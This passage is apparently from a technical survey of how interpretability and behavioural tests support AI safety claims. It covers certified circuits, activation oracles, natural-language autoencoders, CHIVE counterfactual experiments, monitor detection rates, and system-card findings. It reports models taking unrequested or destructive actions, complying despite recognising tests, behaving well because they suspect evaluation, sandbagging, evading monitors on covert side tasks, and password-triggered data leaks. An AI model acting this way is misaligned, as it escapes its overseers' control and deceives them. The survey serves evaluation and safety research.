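A certificate can also cover a circuit's stability rather than its agreement with the network. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) guarantee that the circuit stays the same when the examples used to find it change slightly. They run a search method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In their default setting for images, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of each subset. A component enters the certified circuit only if they can be confident that more than 95% of such runs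 would select it.

Changing one example can affect a run only if the subset includes that example, which happens 40% of the time. One change can therefore lower a component's share of the runs by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, so a majority still selects it. Two changes could lower the share by 64 points, enough to lose the majority, so the default setting guarantees the result for only one added, removed or replaced example, with 99.9% confidence. With larger datasets, the guarantee covered up to 59 changes.

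A search method that always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues measured accuracy separately, and their results show how much a certified circuit can differ from the model. On one set of unusually hard photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. The researchers take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. But if the circuits are meant to explain when the network recognizes an object, their exclusion is at most about 0.07. The test also used only images of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

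Evaluators often watch results come in and stop when the results look good, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses a sequence of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true average, however often the evaluator looks. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the looks, giving the nth look a share of 6/(π²n²). After 2,000 tests of a score between 0 and 1, its margin of error is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that allows only one look.

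A second version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a 20-fold gain rules that value out. This method works especially well when scores vary little. It reduced the margin to about 0.005 for circuits that complete the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small.

In that experiment, researchers ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's activations, and scored the circuit by the share of the model's preference for the right name that returned. For a circuit of 13 heads, 357 tests were enough to certify an average score above 0.95. A circuit of only three heads also passed, after 840 tests, so the certificate didn't distinguish a fuller account from a partial one.

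An average of 0.95 is possible even with complete failure on 5% of the tests, and the average depends on which tests the evaluator chooses. Asiaee compared a digit network with a version that kept half of one layer's units. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each test swapped about 10% of the remaining units' activations between images, but 68.9% of the time when each test swapped about half.

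### Network size

| Method | What it guarantees | Where the guarantee holds | Example of network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | A minimum accuracy | All inputs of a finite task | 8,320 parameters |
| Hadad and colleagues | A circuit's score stays close to the network's | Small regions around three images | About 273,000 parameters |
| Anani and colleagues | The same components stay in the circuit | Small changes to the examples, with 99.9% confidence | GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters |
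| Asiaee | A minimum average score | A chosen distribution of tests, with 95% confidence | GPT-2 small |

Compact proofs are limited because unexplained errors accumulate and because each architecture and task needs new shortcuts. Verified circuits are limited by how long verification takes. Exact verification is NP-hard even for networks made of simple piecewise linear units, so the time can grow very quickly with network size, and the search for a circuit needs a separate proof attempt for each component. Hadad and colleagues usually stopped an attempt after 45 seconds. They allowed 120 seconds when checking the ordinary photograph circuits for agreement under patching, and 31% of those checks still ran out of time.

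The two statistical methods work on larger networks because they only have to run the network many times. But they can miss a rare input on which the circuit and the network disagree.

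## Testing written explanations on changed prompts

Proofs need a claim stated mathematically, but some newer tools produce only ordinary-language descriptions of what a model's activations mean at one point in one text. Models can also explain in words why they gave an answer. A tester can check either kind of explanation by changing the prompt and seeing whether the explanation predicts the model's response.

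### Tools that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions and requests to guess the tokens just before or after the activations. They tested an oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

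A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the two together to minimize

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

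where h is the activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. Nothing in this formula rewards true statements, and the descriptions often contain false ones. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other means.

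*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can contain enough too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions. This makes a hidden code in the descriptions unlikely, but translation would also preserve a consistent mistake.

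*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader could. A fair test therefore has to compare the oracle with a reader who has only the text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

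### Predicting the answer to a different question

If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to changed questions. The idea goes back at least to 2017, but they were the first to measure it for free-form explanations. Language models wrote the changed questions, and people inferred the answer wherever the explanation implied one. The two measures are:

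precision = share of these inferred answers that match the model's actual answers

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions for which the explanation implies an answer

One way to measure similarity is by shared words. If we ignore "can", "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one of three distinct words, so a set with only these two questions has a generality of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

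Precision tests whether the model gives answers that the explanation rules out. Generality measures only how varied the explanation's predictions are, so it doesn't test how much of the model's behavior the explanation covers. For example, if the model also says that bats can fly, the explanation "all birds can fly" scores no lower on either measure, because it implies no answer about bats.

On yes-or-no questions, the precision of GPT-4's explanations was between 81% and 84%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, but then answered that it was not hard to find pork belly there. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.01), so asking people whether an explanation sounds right can't replace the test.

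For open-ended answers, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the model's output is in the set of outputs the reader expects. That set must be much smaller than the set of all possible outputs, for the same reason that a rule must be sharp as well as valid.

Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have guessed the new answer from the old one. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have other models make each prediction with and without the explanation:

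normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. For 18 models on tasks such as diagnosing heart disease from a short patient profile, the gain was between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. That principle implies that it would also stay on course if the men and women traded places, but in that case it swerved.

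Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, had models choose a financial advisor for a client and name the three most influential of 18 facts about the client. They changed one fact at a time to see whether the choice changed, and kept one fact while hiding the others to see whether the choice stayed the same. On either test, an unnamed fact mattered more than the least influential named fact in about 58% of cases. Unlike precision, this comparison can find causes that the explanation missed. But it probably overstates the problem, because it compares the highest of 15 scores with the lowest of three, and each score comes from only three trials.

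### A mistake about random numbers

These studies use questions from standard datasets or invented profiles. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for behaviors that needed explaining in mostly real conversations with chatbots. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the answers, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it.
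3. An AI agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. The model answers each edited prompt another 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said it was between 2 and 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. According to the agent, the names "max" and "min" together suggest a range so strongly that Gemma follows them instead of the arithmetic.

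To turn such experiments into test questions, Karvonen and colleagues use claims of the form "this edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out anything in between. By these thresholds, some of the agent's edits come out as follows:

| Edit | Answers with the mistake | Does the edit matter? |
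|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% | Yes |
| Only "max" becomes "a" | 17% | Yes |
| Only "min" becomes "offset" | 7% | Yes |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Only the function remains, without the rest of the script | 93% | No |
| A comment explains what the parameters do | 73% | No |
| The user asks Gemma to find bugs | 43% | Left out |

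A correct explanation has to predict when the mistake will disappear and when it will stay. "Gemma can't work out the range of this function" is over-general, because it predicts that the mistake will remain after the change to "a" and "b". "The rest of the script confuses Gemma" is over-specific, because it predicts that the mistake will disappear when the function stands alone. A third candidate, "the name 'max' misleads Gemma", correctly predicts the results of both edits and fails only when "max" stays and "min" becomes "offset". The agent's explanation correctly predicts all three results.

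The edits with intermediate results are harder to interpret. "Upper" and "lower" also suggest a range, but they produced the mistake much less often than "max" and "min". In its report, the agent also rejects the idea that Gemma avoids pointing out a bug because it is trying to be helpful, although asking for bugs halved the rate of the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured outcomes and don't treat the agent's explanations as ground truth.

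### Three tools against the transcript

The main test used 1,294 claims about Gemma, about half of them true. Karvonen and colleagues had removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once, or the result did not reproduce. The false claims were still plausible, since the agent had selected each edit as worth trying.

A predictor model read the transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA, or an SAE with described features. The tools could only read activations, because changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment itself. The table shows the predictors' AUCs for telling true claims from false ones:

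| Information | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Neither more tool calls nor better prompts for using the tools made a difference. The tools also didn't help on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims, or with a second model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering.

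The predictors did use the tools' output. In one NLA description for the random-number function, Gemma was "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which correctly suggested that the names caused the behavior. But most descriptions mentioned only the feature of the prompt and the behavior, which were usually already visible in the transcript. Of 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the causal link appeared in the NLA descriptions for only three, or 0.6%. Applying the NLA to every token of the transcript raised this to 1.2%.

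When a description didn't mention a cause, predictors seem to have taken this as evidence that the cause didn't matter. For example, when asked to write a script about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected", Gemma invented a story about secret charity work. Changing "crew" to "fans" prevented this. The NLA's description at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and after reading it, the predictor lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.34 to 0.20.

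This tendency shows up in the totals. With the NLA, Opus recognized 63% of the edits that mattered, down from 73%, but was right about 81% of those that didn't, up from 74%. Given the number of claims of each kind, the coverage of its predictions fell by 10 points, while their exclusion rose from about 76% to 79%.

### Where the tools might still help

The same kinds of tools had done well on models with secret words or hidden goals. In those tests, a concept that appears in the activations but nowhere in the text is a strong clue. In CHIVE, the cause is usually a visible part of the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part matters.

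Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is only a proxy, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit, while the tools are most useful where nobody can check the answer, for example when a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. In an online summary, they add that coding errors and odd story choices are simpler than the behaviors developers most want to understand, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent such behaviors more distinctly. They still find it discouraging that the tools failed on the simple cases, and would treat causal claims from these tools only as "suggestive evidence". On a forum copy of the summary, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the researchers calls the test fair and the result a negative update, but says they had most expected interpretability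 to help elsewhere.

People often defend such tools as a way to find hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues took four cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of a behavior, and asked two older Claude models to guess the cause from only a description of the behavior. In every case, the NLA's answer was among each model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four published cases are a small sample, but they suggest that choosing between hypotheses is often harder than thinking of them.

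Models' own explanations did worse on CHIVE than in Mayne and colleagues' study. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model didn't help predictors at all. After training on CHIVE's explanations, both models wrote more specific explanations. These helped weak predictors but were often wrong, which misled strong ones. The two studies also had different results on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own reactions to edits did no better than another model with the same training. The tasks may explain the difference, since simple profiles with a few fixed features leave much less to explain than long conversations.

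It is unclear whether the activations contain the missing causal information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed, and tested whether NLA descriptions could reveal whether it would. They had improved the NLA by giving it activations from more layers and earlier tokens and by rewarding true claims. These changes helped on most of their other tests but not on this one, and longer training did not help on it either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues also consider this possible, in which case a tester would need to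 examine the network's weights or circuits. But they think it is also possible that the information is there and current tools fail to express it.

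## Which safety claims each test supports

*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists dictionary features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Suppose a company monitors the "strategic manipulation" feature while a model talks to users. Someone may conclude that the model is manipulating a user when the feature fires, and that it isn't when the feature doesn't fire. These conclusions need different evidence, and the usual validation mostly provides evidence for the first.

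### Alarms and all-clears

An alarm infers that a concept is present because the feature fired. The probability that this inference is right is P(concept given active), which raters estimate by reading texts that activate the feature and checking them for the concept. An all-clear infers that the concept is absent because the feature didn't fire. This inference is wrong when the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire, and raters can't learn how often that happens by reading only the activating texts.

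Bayes' rule gives the probability that the concept is present despite the silence:

P(concept given silent) = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Here b is the base rate of the concept, s is the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present, and f is the probability that it fires when the concept is absent. If b and f are both small, the probability that the concept is present when the feature is silent is about b(1 − s). Silence therefore lowers the original risk b by a fraction of about s, and someone who doesn't know s can't tell whether that is most of the risk or hardly any.

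Suppose the model has a million conversations and manipulates the user in 200 of them:

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 57 | 3 |
| Feature is silent | 143 | 999,797 |

The alarms are right 95% of the time. The all-clears are right 99.986% of the time, but someone who declared every conversation clean without looking at any would be right 99.98% of the time. The rate of manipulation is 200 per million across all conversations and still 143 per million among those that raise no alarm, because s is only 57/200, or 28.5%. A rater who reads the 60 activating conversations will reasonably approve the label but learn nothing about the 143 manipulative conversations that raised no alarm.

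Even for alarms, the usual validation covers only activations as strong as those the raters saw. If raters read the strongest examples but the company sounds an alarm at any activation above zero, the company is relying on cases that nobody checked. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, activated more weakly on other monuments. The company can make alarms more reliable by raising the threshold to match the examples, but this can only lower s or leave it unchanged, so it often weakens the all-clears.

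To support an all-clear, the tester has to find cases of the concept without using the feature, for example by generating them or labeling ordinary data. A high average s over those cases may not be enough, because feature absorption can make a feature consistently fail to activate on one kind of manipulation.

### "The model never does X"

An all-clear concerns one conversation, whereas the claim that a model never does X concerns every input in the scope. For this claim, let B be the set of everything the model does, as pairs of an input and a response, and let P be the set of pairs that the explanation allows. X is the set of pairs that show the unwanted behavior. The explanation rules out X if two conditions hold:

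B ⊆ P

P ∩ X = ∅

The first condition requires a coverage of exactly 1, and the second requires the explanation to rule out X. Neither condition involves exclusion, so the explanation can allow many things the model never does, as long as X isn't one of them.

A safety claim might be that a bank's chatbot never reveals a customer's address. One explanation of the bot's behavior is that it only chooses from approved replies, none of which contains an address. If the bot writes its own reply in one case out of a thousand, this explanation is false and doesn't rule out an address in those replies. Another explanation is that the bot always replies in English. Even if this is true of every reply, it doesn't support the claim, because "She lives at 12 Mill Road" is also in English.

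Program analysis, the automatic checking of software, regularly uses explanations that are far too general. Suppose a program reads a whole number x between 0 and 10 and computes x − x, which is always 0. A simple analyzer tracks only the range of each value, not the fact that both terms are the same x, so it gives the answer's range as −10 to 10. Only one of the 21 whole numbers in that range ever occurs, so the exclusion is about 0.05. The range is an over-approximation, meaning that the method guarantees it contains every possible answer, so it still proves that the answer never reaches 50.

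Because the range is loose, the analyzer can't prove some true claims. For example, the answer is never 5, but the analyzer can't rule out 5 because it lies within the range. Compact proofs make the same tradeoff, since a poor explanation gives a bound that is true but too low.

For a language model, the difficult part is guaranteeing coverage, which testers can usually only estimate from a sample. If the explanation forbids X, every occurrence of X is also a coverage failure, so

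rate of X ≤ 1 − coverage

With a coverage of 0.999, X could occur in up to one response in 1,000. A service with a million responses a day could then have up to 1,000 cases of X a day, and the explanation would give no reason to expect fewer.

The explanation may not add much to this bound. By the 3/n rule, finding no coverage failures in about 3,000 random responses limits the rate of X to 0.1%. But anyone who can recognize X could get the same limit without an explanation by finding no X in those responses. An explanation helps more if its coverage follows from the network's structure, as in a proof, or if its predictions are easier to check than X itself. Easier checks matter for behavior such as deception, which a reader may not recognize in a response.

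### Causes and missing mechanisms

Claims about why a model did something need another kind of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels: associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in one particular case. Evidence for one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. They illustrate the levels with a model that refuses some requests:

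- A probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations. This shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it.
- Editing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the edit has an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).
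- On one jailbroken prompt, a certain edit would have made the model refuse. This supports a claim about that run only.

Average effects and average faithfulness can hide opposite changes in individual cases, so explaining a single action requires studying that action.

Joshi and colleagues consider third-level claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about one part of the problem. A tester can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and observe the effect, whereas nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The harder part, as in causal probing, is making sure that the edit is complete and selective.

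For the claim that no other mechanism contributes to a behavior, Barez and colleagues define two useful scores. S is the proposed set of components:

necessity = 1 − (performance with S ablated / performance of the full model)

sufficiency = performance with everything outside S ablated / performance of the full model

In the earlier example of a model with two identical circuits, each circuit has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0. If S is one of two parts that only work together, its necessity is 1 and its sufficiency may be 0. So both scores have to be high. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing them with the scores of random components of the same size, and checking whether the results hold for paraphrased inputs.

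Both scores are averages over the test prompts. Suppose someone has trained a model to leak data whenever a prompt contains a certain password. The components behind the leak may do nothing on prompts without the password. If none of the test prompts contain it, S can score 1 on both measures while leaving out the leak mechanism, which matters far more for safety than the mechanism S describes.

The table matches five common claims with the tests they need. The last column gives the strongest evidence among the studies discussed so far.

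| Claim | Tests it needs | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents a property | Cases with and without the property that look the same from outside; a control model; a reliable edit if the network is supposed to use the property | A probe that distinguishes two models' identical denials, only one of which is false |
| A monitor works at a stated false-alarm rate | Known cases of the behavior, and enough ordinary cases to measure false alarms at a threshold fixed in advance | Lie probes tested at false-alarm rates of 1% to 5% |
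| An action had a stated cause | Changing that cause alone, then changing each plausible rival | Edited prompts with repeated answers, as in CHIVE; swaps of names and positions in the IOI circuit |
| No other mechanism contributes | High necessity and sufficiency; a search for backups and for inputs that activate other mechanisms | Proofs that the rest of a small image network can't change a circuit's score by more than a set amount, near particular images |
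| A behavior never occurs | Proof that the explanation covers everything the network does in the scope and forbids the behavior | Exact checks of rules for boosted trees; proofs for small networks with finite tasks |

Researchers have results on large language models for the first three rows. The last two rows require guarantees about inputs that nobody has run, and such guarantees exist only for much smaller models. Even the proofs in the fourth row wouldn't reveal a second circuit that gives the same answer as the first, because changing the second has no effect while the first is intact.

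### Interpretability claims in system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic now includes evidence from inside the model in some of these cards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes an analysis with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, looking for places where the model's internal representations differed from what it wrote or went beyond what its behavior showed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

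Some of the groups sound worrying. In one, the model took a consequential action the user hadn't asked for while internally representing the user as having approved it. In another, it represented a situation as a test of whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. Anthropic concluded that the findings were consistent with those for earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern.

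Anthropic chose transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged. Most came from an early snapshot of the model, and all the activations in the analysis came from that snapshot. The analysis can support the claim that a pattern occurs in some flagged transcripts. It can't show how common the pattern is elsewhere or rule out other patterns in unflagged transcripts. Later training may also have changed the model.

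The claims about flagged transcripts depend on the NLA's descriptions being true. In one example, the NLA described a long simulated conversation about emotional support as a graded evaluation, although neither the prompts nor the model's responses mentioned graders, so the description can't simply repeat the transcript. But NLA descriptions often contain false details, and an NLA may tend to mention graders regardless of what the model represents. Researchers could check this by counting such mentions in similar conversations with real users, or by suppressing the supposed representation and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

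Other findings concern what caused an action. The model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the NLA's descriptions suggested that it had already decided. If so, changing the reasoning should not change the action. A tester could check this by replacing the reasoning with an argument for the opposite conclusion. If the model then refuses, the decision was less settled than the descriptions suggested.

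The same card contains an all-clear. Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging (deliberately hiding abilities), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. What this is worth depends on how many instances the monitoring would have caught. If it catches a share s of them and finds none in n independent completions, the 3/n rule limits the true rate p to about

p ≤ 3/(ns)

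with 95% confidence. A monitor that catches one case in ten gives a limit ten times weaker than a perfect monitor would. The relevant s is for a model that tries to avoid detection, and Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool its assessments. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, so a value of s from tests on earlier models may be too high.

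Anthropic reports in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. A suitable near miss for testing this claim about what the model represents would be the same action with permission. If the supposed representation of transgression is just as strong when a user has asked the model to delete a file, "destructive action" describes it better, and the claim about awareness is too strong.

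Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. Researchers intervened on the model's activations to inhibit its representations of evaluation awareness, then repeated their behavioral audits. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card, quotes the result that certain kinds of misaligned behavior increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, while effects on other evaluations were limited. Anthropic also included this kind of intervention in its system card for Mythos Preview.

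If suspicion of a test plays no part in the model's good behavior, inhibiting that suspicion should leave the behavior unchanged. The test gave some evidence against this reassuring claim. Anthropic suggests another explanation, that considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognizes attempted misuse, in real use as well as in tests. The limited effects on other evaluations fit this explanation. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to test. One way would be to inhibit the same representations on misuse requests from actual users. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the model should cooperate more with those requests too. If the original worry is right, its behavior should change little, provided it already takes the requests to be real.

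The intervention may also have been incomplete. Mowshowitz reports, with some qualification, that it reduced the model's verbalized awareness of being tested but had little effect on its unverbalized awareness. If the model still suspected a test without saying so, the modest increase in bad behavior could understate how much its good behavior depends on that suspicion.

For all these results, it would help to know in advance which findings would change the developer's decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that a later model's scores on biological evaluations rose, and asks how much higher they would have had to be to trigger the next risk threshold. The same question applies to the NLA analysis. Its findings already include awareness of wrongdoing and knowingly failing tests, so it isn't obvious what would count as an indicator of significant misalignment.

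### The dispute over proving absence

The case for looking inside models is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Neel Nanda, who worked on the study of why lies are hard to label, once accepted a strong version of this argument, that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argued against it in 2025. People who make the argument clearly see the flaws of behavioral tests but tend to assume that interpretability has none as serious. But networks store many features in overlapping directions, and the best tools for separating them leave errors.

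Showing that a model lacks a particular mechanism is especially hard. Researchers who look for a deception circuit and find none may have missed one, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule it out. The coverage condition applies here too, because an explanation that leaves out part of the network gives no evidence about what that part can do.

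One reply to Nanda suggests that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the gap by running only the part they understood, leaving out the rest and any deception circuit it contained. P would then be the system people use, so the system's behavior would lie within P by construction and meet the first condition. Researchers would still have to show that P excludes X, and the smaller system would have to be capable enough to be useful.

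Nanda agreed that this might work under a stricter definition of understanding than researchers use today. An SAE's reconstruction of the activations can carry information that the feature descriptions omit, for example in the exact strengths of the features, so the part counted as understood could include things that nobody understands. The last few percent would also probably be a long list of rules of thumb, which might be individually harmless but combine in unexpected ways. Nanda's main doubt was whether anyone could reach 99.9%.

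Another participant, citing the causal scrubbing results, said that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of a model that it covers. That figure depends on what counts as explained, and the hypotheses about the parentheses network scored higher. Even those scores are far below 99.9%, and that network was very small.

A more modest proposal is to find out whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, without trying to prove that it is absent. This would be enough if AI models help to build their successors, because a deceptive model might preserve its goals in each new generation, while a mostly well-meaning one might help to correct its own faults. Distinguishing these two cases requires much less than a complete inventory of mechanisms.

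A trend is easier to measure than an absence, but missed cases can still distort it. Apart from false alarms, the number of alarms is proportional to bs, where b is the base rate of deception and s is the share that the monitor catches. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of deceptive episodes in one generation of models and 20% in the next. If deception doubles from 10 to 20 episodes per million conversations, the alarms fall from 6 to 4 per million. Someone who assumed that s was constant would conclude that deception had fallen by a third. The proposal therefore requires measuring s again for every generation.

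A more general argument for internal evidence is that behavioral tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one if both give the same responses in every test people can run. Interpretability would then be necessary in some situations. This doesn't show that current methods can tell the two models apart, but it explains why someone could share all of Nanda's doubts and still want the research to continue, as Nanda does.

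### What imperfect evidence can add

Nanda doesn't expect either behavioral tests or interpretability to become highly reliable against a system much more intelligent than people. For the powerful but less intelligent systems that may come first, the aim is to combine imperfect safeguards so that deception becomes riskier for the model. Besides interpretability, these could include reading the model's written reasoning, editing that reasoning so the model believes it isn't in a test, and asking many copies the same question to look for inconsistencies.

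*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a more hopeful starting point. Potts expects interpretability to help with safety in the long run but sees no success story yet. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem in its behavior and fixed it by changing its training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit. If Potts had to assess a model's risk in the near term with a livelihood at stake, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to expose weaknesses. Analyses of activations would support those tests and might replace some of them once they began to fail, which Potts thinks will happen as situations become more adversarial.

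How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a behavioral monitor catches 80% of deceptive episodes and an interpretability monitor catches 50%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of episodes. If the second monitor catches only episodes that the first already catches, they still miss 20%. If it catches everything the first one misses, they miss none. The second monitor catches 50% in all three cases, so testing it by itself can't distinguish them.

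The most useful test cases are known episodes of deception that the behavioral monitor failed to flag. Developers can create them by training models to deceive or by having people try to evade the monitor. Anthropic's NLA analysis of Mythos 5.1 instead started with transcripts that behavioral monitoring had flagged. This analysis can help people understand the flagged cases, but it can't measure how many missed cases the NLA would catch.
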